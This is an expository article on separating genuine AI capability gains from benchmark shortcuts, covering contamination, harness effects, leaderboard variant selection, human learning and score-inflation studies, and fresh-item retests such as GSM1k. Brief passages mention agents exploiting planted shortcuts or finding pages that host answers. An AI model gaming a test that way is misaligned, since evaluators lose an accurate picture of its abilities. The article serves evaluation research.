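# Telling Real Capability Gains from Benchmark-Specific Shortcuts in AI Evaluation

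## What a benchmark score measures and how it can rise without new skill

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers and companies use to compare AI systems. Each task is called an item, and the score is usually the percentage of items a system gets right. When a new system outscores an old one, it may have gained capability, meaning that it does better across a whole kind of task, including new tasks. It may instead have improved at that benchmark and little else. A shortcut is any way of raising a benchmark score without improving performance on the wider tasks the benchmark represents. A score of 80% looks the same whether it comes from skill or a shortcut, so telling them apart takes further tests.

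A benchmark score is only indirect evidence of a skill. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon, a task and a metric. In GSM8K, a well-known set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to give short answers to word problems, and the metric is an exact match with the right answer. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures, and ordinary design choices can weaken it. The AIME, an American mathematics contest that many AI developers use as a benchmark, forbids calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a model can solve problems with awkward numbers. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences, and only about half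 of the papers (53.4%) offered any evidence of construct validity.

### How developers train and test a model

Most of these systems are large language models, which learn in stages. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of writing and code. Some developers add a midtraining stage on selected material after most of pretraining is done. Fine-tuning continues training on a much smaller set of examples, typically questions with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model grades the attempts, and training makes the behavior that received high grades more likely.

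Benchmark material can enter training at any of these stages. The report on *Olmo 3* (2025), a model whose developers publish its training data, cites evidence that memorisation is strongest near the end of training, so the developers concentrated their search for benchmark items on midtraining.

A benchmark score also depends on the software and computing resources used to run the test. A harness is the software that presents items to a model, gives it tools and memory, and collects its answers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, found that changing only the harness (which it calls a "scaffold") made a difference of up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. Anthropic ran the same Claude model in the same harness on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, and varied only the limits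 on computing resources. Success rates rose as those limits were loosened.

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the test set-up, and flaws in the set-up can make a model look worse than it is. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) point to capable agents (models that act through tools over many steps) that fail a task because they hit a CAPTCHA or a rate limit. If testers remove the obstacle before testing the next model, the score goes up, though the new model may be no better than the old one.

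### The routes to a higher score

The best-known way a score can rise without new skill is contamination, the presence of benchmark items or their answers in a model's training data. A contaminated model can recall an answer instead of working it out. Developers guard against this mostly by searching for matching text. OpenAI looked for runs of 13 shared words for GPT-3 and shared strings of 50 characters for GPT-4. Copies still get through. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) searched Olmo 3's training data and found word-for-word copies of at least 49.5% of the test set of ZebraLogic, a logic-puzzle benchmark. The copies were in the reinforcement-learning data, which is used at a later stage of training than the one where the developers had concentrated their search. Outsiders could find the error only because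 the data were public, and the developers have since fixed it.

Text matching has a deeper weakness in that it can miss soft contamination, which is training data that match benchmark items in meaning but not in wording. Spiesberger and colleagues count a training item as a semantic duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item. In one of their examples, from a benchmark of short Python exercises called MBPP, the test item asks for a function that flattens a nested list, and its reference solution keeps a stack of unfinished pieces. The training data held a function that does the same job by calling itself, with different variable names and a different description. A filter that compares strings would not match the two. The researchers ran published filters over the duplicates they had confirmed, and no single filter removed more than 6.5% of them.

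Spiesberger and colleagues found at least one such duplicate for every MBPP problem and for about 76% of the problems from CodeForces, a programming-contest site. In their training experiments, most of the gain from practicing on duplicates stayed inside the benchmark. If the practice also helped with other programming, it would be reasonable not to count it against a model, since any large body of code will contain stock exercises like flattening a list, and a human programmer would have met them too.

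Some developers now also look for overlap in meaning. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compares all 1,535 of its training tasks with 3,251 benchmark items by exact match, near-duplicate search and a judgement of meaning. This is a much better check than string matching, but a training task could pass all three parts and still be exactly the same type of task as those in the benchmark.

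Training on the test task means training on material of the same type or format as a benchmark, without using its items. Spiesberger and colleagues credit the phrase to Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues, who used it in 2024. Filters that look for leaked benchmark items can't detect this practice because no items have leaked. Kapoor and colleagues argue that the problem is built into benchmarking, because a task precise enough for a machine to grade is also precise enough to train on. They note that Harbor, a leading platform for evaluating agents, is also a platform for reinforcement learning.

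A benchmark can shape models even when nobody trains on anything like it. If researchers try many methods and keep the ones that raise a popular score, the surviving methods will suit that benchmark. Bean and colleagues compare this process to contamination. *BAITBENCH* (2026), which studies how agents exploit planted shortcuts, likewise lists repeated querying of the same held-out test as one way test information reaches a model.

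Surface cues, which predict the answer but have nothing to do with the skill, are a much older worry. Psychologists speak of the Clever Hans effect, after a horse of the early 1900s that seemed to do arithmetic but was reacting to unintended signals from its questioners. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) collects similar examples from machine learning. In one, a neural network detected pneumonia in X-rays from several hospitals but did surprisingly badly on scans from new hospitals. The network had learned to recognise the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible in the scan. Some hospitals had far more pneumonia than others, so the hospital alone predicted the diagnosis reasonably well.

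Researchers normally split their data at random, train on one part and test on the other. This would not have exposed the shortcut, because a random split puts the same hospitals, and the same tokens, on both sides. A model can score well on such a test by using either the lungs or the token, and only data from other hospitals will show which it uses. Similarly, if the correct options in a multiple-choice text benchmark tended to be the longest, a model could use that pattern to score better on new questions by the same writers.

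A model can also exploit the way it is scored. Epoch AI warns that an agent with web access may find a page that hosts the answers. Kapoor and colleagues note that always guessing raises scores on multiple-choice medical questions but would do harm in a clinic.

### Reporting the best of several variants

The last way a score can rise requires no change to any model. Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where users put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better reply. A statistical method called the Bradley–Terry model turns the votes into ratings. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) found that a few companies could test many variants privately and publish only the one they liked. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4.

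Every measured rating is a true rating plus some error, and whoever picks the highest of several tends to pick a lucky error. Suppose that N variants are equally good and that their errors are independent, with a standard deviation of σ. By standard results for the normal distribution, the best of them will on average overshoot its true rating by this much:

| Variants tested | Expected overshoot |
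|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ |
| 27 | 2.0σ |
| 50 | 2.25σ |

Singh and colleagues tested this by submitting one model twice under different names. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena, the organisation behind the leaderboard, replied that the margins of error overlap and the difference is noise. That is correct, but a company that may publish the 1069 and withdraw the 1052 gets a higher rank because of that noise.

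How much this matters in practice depends on σ, which the two sides dispute. Singh and colleagues report their simulated effect inconsistently (about 100 points from 10 variants in one place, about 50 from 20 in another), and Arena objects that they chose the spread of their simulated variants arbitrarily. Arena's own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes come in. Arena's argument is stronger on this point, because the luck that raised a variant's early score doesn't carry over to new votes. LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 therefore lets any company test several variants, but marks the score of a model tested before release as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive.

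However, collecting new votes does not help when a variant wins because it suits the people who vote on Arena, or when the company releases a different model. The software developer Simon Willison reported that the Llama 4 model that had done so well on the leaderboard was not the one Meta released to the public.

The table also overstates how much a real company can gain by luck, because variants of one model tend to fail on the same items. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants need the same correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how similar they are. They also checked a different board, the Open LLM Leaderboard, and found that 391 of 394 gaps between neighbouring models lacked statistical support even before any correction for hidden variants.

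### Accounting for a gain

A simple piece of accounting helps to keep these routes apart. Write the gain of a new model over an old one as a sum:

gain = item memory + familiarity with the format + test conditions + skill that carries over

Item memory is what a model gains from having seen the benchmark's items in training. Familiarity with the format is what it gains from regularities in how the benchmark is built, such as the layout of the questions and the habits of their writers, so it includes most surface cues. Test conditions are the harness, tools, computing resources and scoring, including any exploitable flaw in the scoring. Skill that carries over is the part that also helps outside the benchmark. The sum excludes any luck that helped a variant get selected; retesting that variant on new items, or with new votes, should remove it.

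In a hypothetical example, evaluators use the same harness to test two models on a benchmark's public items, on fresh items of matching content and difficulty, and on the same fresh items in a different format, such as answering with a word instead of a letter.

| Invented scores (%) | Public items | Fresh items | Fresh items, new format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| New model | 80 | 74 | 68 |
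| Gain | 20 | 14 | 8 |

The gain drops from 20 points to 14 when the items are new, so 6 points come from item memory. It drops from 14 to 8 when the format changes too, so another 6 come from familiarity with the format, and 8 remain. Test conditions contribute nothing, because both models ran in the same harness. If the developer had announced a score of 83 from its own harness, the extra 3 points would have come from test conditions. The old model scored 60 on all three sets, which suggests that they are equally hard. If it had dropped to 55 on the new items, they might have been harder, or the old model might also have had some item memory.

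This split is only an accounting convention, because the parts interact and their sizes depend on which change comes first. Suppose the evaluators had changed the format first, and the new model had scored 70 on the public items in the new format while the old one stayed at 60. The gain would then have dropped from 20 to 10 at the first step and from 10 to 8 at the second, attributing 10 points to format and only 2 to memory. The models and the total of 12 are unchanged, but the split differs because a model may remember an item in one layout, so a new layout disrupts that memory as well as the model's format habit.

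Familiarity with a format is sometimes useful in itself. Bean and colleagues report that 21.1% of the benchmarks they reviewed require structured answers, such as JSON, a notation that programs use to exchange data. Someone measuring how well a model reasons should discount a gain that comes from producing valid JSON more often, but that gain matters to a company that feeds the model's output into other software.

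The 8 points that remain after two changes may not carry over to different work. Soft contamination can raise scores even on items that had no duplicate in the training data, so a higher score on fresh items may reflect contamination rather than skill.

Any of these entries may also be due to chance. Epoch AI ran the open model gpt-oss on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 difficult science questions, with various prompts and sampling settings, and the model's average score ranged from 74% to 80%. That six-point difference is as large as the example's entries for memory and for format, but with so few questions it was not statistically significant.

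## Retention tests, transfer tests and score inflation in people

Long before AI researchers faced this problem, psychologists and education researchers needed to find out whether a student had learned the subject or only the test. They do this by testing the student again under different conditions. A retention test checks whether the gain lasts after a delay or after the learner has studied something else. A transfer test uses tasks that differ from the ones the learner practised, either slightly (near transfer) or substantially (far transfer). The methods are easiest to understand in people, where they began, though how well the comparison with machines holds up is a separate question.

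### Learning and performance

Soderstrom and Bjork (2015), in *Learning Versus Performance*, define performance as the temporary changes in behaviour or knowledge that an observer can measure during or just after practice. They define learning as the relatively permanent change that supports later use of a skill, including in new situations. A teacher has to infer learning from the performance they see.

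Scores during practice can differ from what people have learned because some influences on a score are temporary. Schmidt and Bjork (1992), in *New Conceptualizations of Practice*, mention encouragement and feedback, which can raise scores while they last, and fatigue and boredom, which can lower them. In one experiment that Soderstrom and Bjork describe, two groups practised climbing a ladder, and the group with little rest climbed fewer rungs per attempt. After a delay it had caught up with the rested group, because tiredness had hidden how much it was learning during practice.

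Suppose a researcher wants to know whether people learn foreign words better with feedback after every answer or after every fifth. Scores during practice can't settle this, because frequent feedback may raise them only while it is being given. Schmidt and Bjork propose waiting until any temporary effects have worn off, then testing both groups under identical conditions. If one group scores higher on that test, it probably learned more.

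A retention test is a mild transfer test, according to the National Research Council's *Optimizing Long-Term Retention and Transfer* (1991), because test conditions never exactly match practice conditions. In the report's example, a technician has learned to repair a pump in a nuclear power plant. The first real repair may come months later, on a slightly different pump, in the heat. Each of these changes could expose a weakness that the training scores did not.

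### When practice scores point the wrong way

In a well-known experiment, people scored better during practice with the method that taught them less. Shea and Morgan (1979), in *Contextual Interference Effects on the Acquisition, Retention, and Transfer*, had people learn three arm movements, each of which involved knocking over three of six small wooden barriers in a set order as fast as possible. Everyone practised each movement 18 times. One group practised in blocks, finishing all 18 trials of one movement before starting the next. The other group practised the movements in random order.

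The group that practised in blocked order was faster during practice, including in the last set of trials. Shea and Morgan then tested people after 10 minutes and after 10 days, some in blocked order and some in random order. The group that had practised in random order was now faster, and much faster on the random-order test after 10 days.

This test matched how the random group had practised, which could explain its lead. Schmidt and Bjork answer that the random group also did better on the blocked test, which matched how the other group had practised. But that lead was much smaller, and in their abstract Shea and Morgan claim better retention only for changed conditions, so the blocked test deserves less weight. The transfer tests give further support, because the random group was also better at new movements, most clearly at the most complex one.

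An experiment on memory for names, by Landauer and Bjork in 1978, shows how large such a reversal can be. People saw each name once and then had three chances to recall it during a study phase. A final test followed after 30 minutes of distracting activity. Schmidt and Bjork give these results:

| Other names between successive recall attempts | Correct during study | Correct on the final test |
|---|---|---|
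| None | about 95% | 33% |
| 4 or 5 | about 43% | 41% |

In the study phase alone, the first schedule looked more than twice as good. Nothing came between hearing the material and answering, so people could rely on what they had just heard, but this did not help them half an hour later.

Practising the exact task used in a test isn't always the best preparation for it. Soderstrom and Bjork describe a study in which children threw beanbags at a target on the floor. Some practised only from three feet, others from two and four feet. On a later test from three feet, the children who had never practised at that distance were more accurate.

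A low practice score is still not a good sign. The National Research Council calls the level of original learning the best single predictor of how much people retain, and Schmidt and Bjork note that blocked practice works better when people have had very little practice. But practice scores are weak evidence for choosing between two training methods, and trainees' own opinions may be no more reliable. British postal workers learning to type postcodes learned least from the practice schedules they liked best.

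### What a man with a span of 79 digits had learned

A gain can last and take hundreds of hours of work but still be very narrow. *Acquisition of a Memory Skill* (Ericsson, Chase and Faloon, 1980) describes a student who raised his digit span from 7 to 79 in more than 230 hours of practice. Digit span is the length of the longest list of random digits that someone can repeat in order after hearing it once, and it is about seven for most people.

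*Skilled Memory* (Chase and Ericsson, 1980) gives a fuller account of the man, whom it calls SF. He was an undergraduate with an average memory and, for a college student, average intelligence. An experimenter read SF digits at one per second. The next list was one digit longer if he repeated the digits correctly and one digit shorter if he made a mistake. After each trial, SF described what he had been thinking, and the researchers used these descriptions to work out his method.

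For four days SF just repeated the digits to himself, and on the fourth he said he had reached his limit. On the fifth day his span jumped. He was a good long-distance runner, and he reported that he had begun to code groups of digits as running times. For example, 3492 became 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. Later he used ages for groups that could not be times, such as 89.6 years, a very old man, for 896. After about 100 sessions he could code 95% of the digits.

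SF also needed to recall the groups in the right order. He could keep only three or four in order at once, so he arranged them in a hierarchy, with no more than four groups in a cluster. Chase and Ericsson call this a retrieval structure. Most of the list was by then in long-term memory, and after an hour's session he could recall more than 90% of the digits he had heard that day.

The researchers tested this explanation by changing the digits. Before SF had started using ages, they gave him sequences that could not be running times, and his average span fell from 15.9 to 12.7. On the first run of lists that day, his span dropped almost to his starting level. It partly recovered as he adapted, for instance by turning 564 into 6:04 and remembering that he had converted it. A few days later, the researchers used only sequences that could be running times, and his span rose from 15.3 to 19.5.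 If practice had simply enlarged his memory, the choice of digits should not have mattered so much.

After three months of practice with digits, SF's span for consonants was about six. He had no way to turn letters into running times. His short-term memory seems not to have grown, since he never held more than six digits by repeating them to himself, even when his total span was more than ten times that.

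SF's ability to remember digits really had improved. He could also memorise a grid of 50 digits, and after six months he did it at least as well as famous memory experts had done. But psychologists use digit span to measure the capacity of short-term memory, and his score of 79 was misleading as a measure of that. In the terms used earlier for benchmarks, the test had lost its construct validity for SF because of his practice, though the test itself had not changed. A single case can't show how often practice is this narrow, but it does show that a score can rise tenfold while the underlying capacity stays about the same.

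Gains can also fail to last. Chase and Ericsson mention a 1925 study in which kindergarten children raised their average digit span from 4.3 to 6.4 over 78 days of practice. The improvement was gone within five months.

### How high-stakes tests inflate scores

In schools, the people who prepare students for a test often have a stake in the scores. A high-stakes test brings rewards or penalties for students, teachers or schools based on its results. Score inflation is a rise in test scores that exceeds the rise in the ability the test is meant to measure.

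Score inflation can happen without any cheating, because a test covers only part of a subject. For example, a mathematics course might have 100 equally important topics and a yearly test that always draws on the same 40. At first, students can answer half the possible questions on every topic. Teachers then move time from the other 60 topics to these 40, and students end up answering 80% of questions on the tested topics but only 40% on the rest. The test score rises by 30 points, but knowledge of the whole course rises by only 6, to 0.4 × 80 + 0.6 × 40 = 56%, so 24 points of the gain are inflation.

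More generally, let *w* be the share of the subject that the test covers, *T* the gain on tested material and *U* the gain on everything else. Then

inflation = (1 − *w*) × (*T* − *U*)

There is no inflation if the test covers the whole subject or if students improve equally on tested and untested material. The formula leaves out other sources of inflation, such as cheating and drilling students in one style of question. Schools can also raise a grade's average by holding weak students back in the grade below.

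An audit test is a second test of the same subject that nobody has taught to. In the example, an audit that drew evenly on all 100 topics would give 56% and reveal the inflation. One that drew only on the 60 neglected topics would give 40% and make it look, wrongly, as if students had got worse overall. An audit therefore has to match the subject well, and most arguments about audit studies are about whether it does.

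### An audit of one school district

In the late 1980s, a critic named Cannell reported that almost all American states claimed above-average test scores. This was possible because "average" meant the average of an earlier sample of students, called the norm group, but it made people wonder whether students were really learning more.

In *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991) studied third-graders in a large, poor urban district. The district used one commercial test, which the researchers call Test C, until 1986 and then switched to another, Test B. In 1990 the researchers gave Test C to 840 students in 36 schools. By then teachers had had four years to adapt to Test B and little reason to prepare students for Test C.

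The scores are grade equivalents. A score of 3.7 is what an average student gets in the seventh month of third grade, roughly when the district held its tests, and each tenth is one month of school. These are the medians across schools:

| Test and year | Mathematics | Reading |
|---|---|---|
| Test C, 1986 (last official year) | 4.25 | 3.8 |
| Test B, 1987 (first official year) | 3.7 | 3.0 |
| Test B, 1990 | 4.3 | 3.1 |
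| Test C, 1990 (given by the researchers) | 3.83 | 3.4 |

In mathematics, scores dropped by about half a school year when Test B replaced Test C, then climbed back within a few years. Koretz and colleagues describe this as the traditional pattern. The drop alone is poor evidence of inflation, because Test B also had a more recent and tougher norm group. The 1990 results on Test C are better evidence, because the test and the norms were the same as in 1986. Scores on Test C had fallen by about four months while the official mathematics scores were recovering. If the recovery had come from better mathematics skills, scores on Test C should have risen somewhat too.

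After Koretz and colleagues adjusted Test C scores to newer norms, the median school scored about six months lower in mathematics on Test C than on Test B. Five of the 36 schools scored at least a year lower, and one scored more than three years lower.

The reading results were less clear. Scores on Test B never recovered, and in 1990 the median school did about equally well on Tests B and C once the norms were comparable. However, scores on Test C had fallen by four months since 1986. Perhaps the 1986 scores were inflated and the inflation faded when teachers stopped preparing students for Test C, but a real decline in reading would have produced the same drop.

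### Do the two tests measure the same thing?

A student can do worse on a second test for reasons other than score inflation. The test may cover different material, use harder types of question, or not matter to the students taking it. Koretz and colleagues designed their study to check for these possibilities.

To check whether lack of effort explained the low scores on Test C, the researchers gave some students a parallel form of Test B, with different questions of the same kind, a few weeks after the official test. The students had no reason to care about their results, so if effort were the explanation, scores should have dropped here too. The medians were only slightly lower, at 4.8 instead of 4.9 in mathematics and 4.1 instead of 4.2 in reading. Having just taken a similar test may have helped the students a little and hidden a small loss of effort, as the researchers acknowledge, but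 it is unlikely to have hidden a loss of six months.

This also suggests that students had not just memorised particular questions. Their preparation, whatever it was, worked about as well on new questions of the same kind, so a retest using such questions would not have revealed a problem with the district's scores.

To keep the content the same, the researchers wrote an alternate test that covered the same material as Test B but asked about it differently. Some questions were open-ended, and some multiple-choice questions had more than one right answer. These questions were probably harder, so comparing raw scores would have been unfair. The researchers therefore also gave the alternate test in two other districts that did not prepare students for Test B, and used the results to work out which scores on the two tests were equivalent. This step, called equating, adjusts for the extra difficulty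 that any student would face.

After equating adjusted for differences in difficulty, students in the audited district still scored seven months (15 percentile points) lower in mathematics on the alternate test than on Test B. In reading, they scored three months (7 percentile points) lower. The tests were also matched in content, so preparation aimed at Test B is the best remaining explanation for the gaps.

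These were preliminary results for one grade in one district. *Source of Lake Wobegon*, a critique of the research on score inflation, argues that the evidence is thin and notes that the district and the tests are unnamed. The criticism is fair, because nobody outside the study can check the original scores. Koretz and colleagues had to promise confidentiality to get access, and one district still withdrew weeks before testing because it feared the political consequences.

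### Texas and the national assessment

During the 1990s, scores on Texas's state test, the TAAS, rose so quickly that people spoke of a "Texas miracle". Students had to pass the TAAS to graduate from high school, and the state used the results in evaluating teachers and principals. *What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared these gains with Texas students' results on the National Assessment of Educational Progress (NAEP), which carries no rewards or penalties.

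The tests use different scales, so Klein and colleagues converted each gain to an effect size, which is the change in the average score divided by the standard deviation of the scores. For comparison, they cite an effect of about 0.25 on third-grade reading from smaller classes in Tennessee. In fourth-grade reading between 1994 and 1998, they found:

| Test | Gain in Texas (effect size) |
|---|---|
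| TAAS | 0.31 to 0.49, depending on the group |
| NAEP, white students | 0.13 |
| NAEP, students of colour | 0.15 |

Black and Hispanic students gained more than white students on the TAAS, which suggested that the gap between the groups was closing, but their gains on the NAEP were nearly equal to those of white students.

Memorising questions can't easily explain the difference, because Texas released its questions after each test and wrote new ones every year. But the new questions closely resembled the old ones in format and content, so teachers could still prepare students for the kind of question they would see.

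Klein and colleagues accept that students may try less hard on the NAEP, but they compare gains, so the effect of low effort cancels out if it was the same in both years. A difference in content does not cancel out. If Texas teachers improved at teaching something that the TAAS covers and the NAEP neglects, the TAAS would rightly show a larger gain. Klein and colleagues reply that the NAEP is a reasonable standard for reading and mathematics in general because a national panel of experts agreed on what it should cover. They also quote Robert Linn, who co-wrote the 1991 study and warned that diverging trends do not prove the NAEP right and the state test wrong. Comparing gains on the two tests provides weaker evidence than the equating in the 1991 study. It is good evidence that Texas children's reading had not improved as much as the TAAS implied, but it does not show how well they had learned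 the state's own curriculum.

Some of the improvement was real. In fourth-grade mathematics, Texas students gained 0.25 to 0.43 on the NAEP between 1992 and 1996, clearly more than students nationally. Their gains on the TAAS were even larger, though measured over slightly different years (1994 to 1998).

The paper came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election and, as Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* describes, seemed to contradict an earlier study from the same research organisation, RAND, in which Grissmer and colleagues had praised Texas for its NAEP results. Grissmer and colleagues compared states after adjusting for their students' backgrounds, whereas Klein and colleagues compared the gains on two tests within Texas. The state's schools could therefore have been better than most and still have reported gains that were much too large.

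## Retesting on new questions of the same kind

When Koretz and colleagues gave students a parallel form of the district's official test, the students did almost as well as on the original, so they could not simply have memorised its questions. AI researchers look for item memory in the same way, using a fresh-item test, which is a retest on new items written to match an existing benchmark in content and difficulty. A model that can solve problems of that kind should do about as well as before, while one that recalls answers from its training data should do worse.

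Researchers first write new items, following the original benchmark's instructions as closely as they can. They match the difficulty, for instance by using the same mix of short and long problems, and check the match, ideally with people or models that have seen neither set. They then run each model on both sets with the same prompt and harness and compare the scores.

Checking the match is the hard part, because a drop in score can come from several places:

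old score − new score = item memory + extra difficulty of the new items + chance

Using more items reduces the part of the score gap that is due to chance, but it doesn't correct for a difference in difficulty between the old and new sets. If a model scores 90% on the old set and 84% on the new one, we can't tell from the scores alone whether it memorised some of the old answers or the new items are harder.

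### New pictures for image classifiers

*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (Recht, Roelofs and colleagues, 2019) reports a well-known early test of this kind and breaks a drop in scores down in much the same way. ImageNet and CIFAR-10 are collections of labelled pictures, and by 2019 researchers had been tuning image-recognition models against the same test pictures for almost ten years. Recht and colleagues built new test sets of 10,000 pictures for ImageNet and 2,000 for CIFAR-10, using the same sources as the originals and giving the labellers the same instructions.

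Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. But the ranking of the models hardly changed, and the better models kept their lead. On ImageNet, AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0%, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, so its lead over AlexNet grew from 26.4 points to 28.2. Tuning on the old pictures could cause such drops, but if it also explained the newer model's lead, that lead should have shrunk.

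Recht and colleagues concluded that their new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest pictures they had collected, they recovered the original scores almost exactly. So even a very careful copy of a benchmark can differ enough in difficulty to change scores by more than ten points. Comparing gains across many models is therefore safer than relying on one model's drop in score.

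This reassuring result may not extend to language models. The image classifiers had not trained on the test pictures, but a language model trains on much of the web, which may include a benchmark's questions with their answers.

### GSM1k

*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) is still the best example of a fresh-item test for language models. The team, who work at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, made a new version of the GSM8K set of school mathematics problems and called it GSM1k.

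People wrote the problems without help from language models. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems and had to invent a new one that took a set number of steps to solve, and the researchers asked for short and long problems in the same proportions as in GSM8K. The writers produced 2,108 problems. A second person then solved each one without seeing the intended answer, and the researchers threw out every problem where the two answers differed. After this check and a general audit, 1,375 problems remained. Their answers tended to be slightly larger numbers than those in GSM8K, and language models do worse with larger numbers, so the researchers removed problems until the answers matched in size too, which left 1,205 problems.

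The researchers checked the match between GSM1k and GSM8K in three ways. First, they showed 19 people sets of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and paid them for identifying the GSM1k problem. The participants were right in 21.8% of 1,205 attempts. Guessing would give 20%, and luck alone would produce a result at least that far from 20% about one time in nine.

Second, 14 people had 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. They solved an average of 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, which suggests that the new problems are no harder. With so few people, though, a 10% difference in difficulty could easily have gone unnoticed.

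The third check used GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data are older than GSM8K and so can't contain it. Each model scored about the same on both sets. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the largest version of GPT-2 solved less than 1% of either set, and a model that fails nearly every question would score about the same even if one set were harder.

The best evidence that the sets match comes from the main results. These are some of them, in per cent:

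| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi-6B-Chat | 43.7 | 35.7 | −8.0 |
| Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL | 82.6 | 75.4 | −7.2 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 75.2 | 69.0 | −6.2 |
| Phi-3-medium (128k) | 86.9 | 82.5 | −4.4 |
| Mistral Medium | 79.0 | 75.5 | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.1 | 92.9 | −0.2 |
| Mistral Large | 85.3 | 85.4 | +0.1 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 80.2 | 82.4 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 79.7 | 83.5 | +3.8 |

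If GSM1k were harder than GSM8k, GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus should have lost points as well. These models serve as a comparison group, like the two districts Koretz and colleagues used, where nobody had prepared students for the test.

The drops were concentrated in certain model families. Almost every version of Phi and Mistral, whatever its size, did worse on the new problems, while the leading models of the time from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google showed little or no drop. The largest drop was 13% in the first version of the paper and 8% in the later version, which is the source of all the other figures here.

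The size of a drop also depends on the prompt. When Zhang and colleagues repeated the test with different worked examples and answer phrasing, the drop for Llama 3 8B Instruct shrank from 6.2 points to 2.3. DeepSeek-Math-7B-RL showed a drop only with the second prompt. With the first, it scored 18.7% on GSM8K and 21.7% on GSM1k, probably because the harness could not parse its answers. With the second, it scored 76.0% and 69.6%, one of the largest drops in the study. A prompt that a model handles badly can therefore hide its memory of benchmark questions.

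### Why the scores dropped

The most obvious explanation for the drops is that test questions leaked into the training data. Zhang and colleagues tested this by measuring the probability each model assigned to the text of the GSM8K test questions, since models tend to assign higher probability to text they have trained on. Models that assigned the questions higher probability tended to have larger drops, but the correlation was modest (0.36).

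Llemma, a mathematics model, was one exception. Its published training data included a few GSM8K problems, but its score barely dropped on the new questions. Math-Shepherd was another, with one of the largest drops even though it did not assign the test questions especially high probability. Its developers had trained it with a second model that graded each step of a solution, and Zhang and colleagues suspect that information about GSM8K's solutions reached Math-Shepherd through this grader. Developers may also collect training data that resemble a benchmark, or test several versions of a model on it and keep the best.

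A model could score much lower on the new problems and still be able to reason. Phi-2 lost about 6 points but still solved half of the new problems, nearly as many as Llama 2 70B, a model more than 25 times its size. Math-Shepherd, a further-trained version of Mistral-7B, is an even clearer case. Mistral-7B scored 39.1% on GSM8K and 36.4% on GSM1k. The extra training added 43.5 points on the old problems and 39.0 on the new ones, so only 4.5 points, about a tenth of the gain, depended on the old problems. The other 39 points may not all be general mathematical skill, because practice on similar material can also inflate scores on unseen problems.

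### How large a drop has to be

A model's score on any set of questions depends partly on which questions happen to be in it. The standard error measures how much a result would typically vary if researchers drew new questions of the same kind. For the gap between a score *p*₁ on *n*₁ questions and a score *p*₂ on *n*₂ different questions, it is

SE = √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ]

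GSM8K has 1,319 test questions and GSM1k has 1,205. For a model that scores 90% on the first and 84% on the second,

SE = √(0.90 × 0.10/1,319 + 0.84 × 0.16/1,205) ≈ 0.013

or 1.3 percentage points. The drop of 6 points is about 4.5 standard errors. Chance produces gaps of more than about two standard errors only 5% of the time, so chance is a very poor explanation here. The 95% confidence interval for the true drop runs from about 3.4 to 8.6 points.

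On a small test, though, a drop in score may be due to chance. The AIME has 30 problems a year. If a model scores 80% on one year's contest and 70% on the next, it has missed three more problems. The standard error of the difference is about 11 points, so a drop of 10 is within chance. Running the model many times on each problem gives a more precise score for those 30 problems, but it doesn't show whether they were easier or harder than usual.

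Even GSM1k is too small to reliably detect modest score inflation. Researchers would need roughly 2,200 questions in each set to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point drop in a model that scores around 85%.

Testing many models brings in luck as well. Zhang and colleagues tested 63 with their standard prompt. If none had a true drop, about one or two would still show a statistically significant drop by chance, and another one or two a significant rise. In fact 17 showed a drop and two a rise. The models all answered the same questions, so their errors are not independent, but an unlucky draw of questions would have hurt the models from OpenAI and Anthropic too. (Anyone who looks up individual models should know that the paper's p-values are half as large as its description of the test implies.)

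Checking whether a *gain* is real takes even more data. In the invented example earlier, a new model beat an old one by 20 points on public items and by 14 on fresh ones. With 1,000 items in each set, the standard error of the 6-point difference between these gains is about 2.9 points if we treat all four scores as independent, so the difference is barely significant.

Two models tested on the same questions tend to get the same ones wrong, so comparing their results question by question removes some of the noise. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends that developers report these paired differences with their standard errors. Pairing can't reduce the noise in a single model's drop from an old set to a fresh one, because the two sets have no questions in common.

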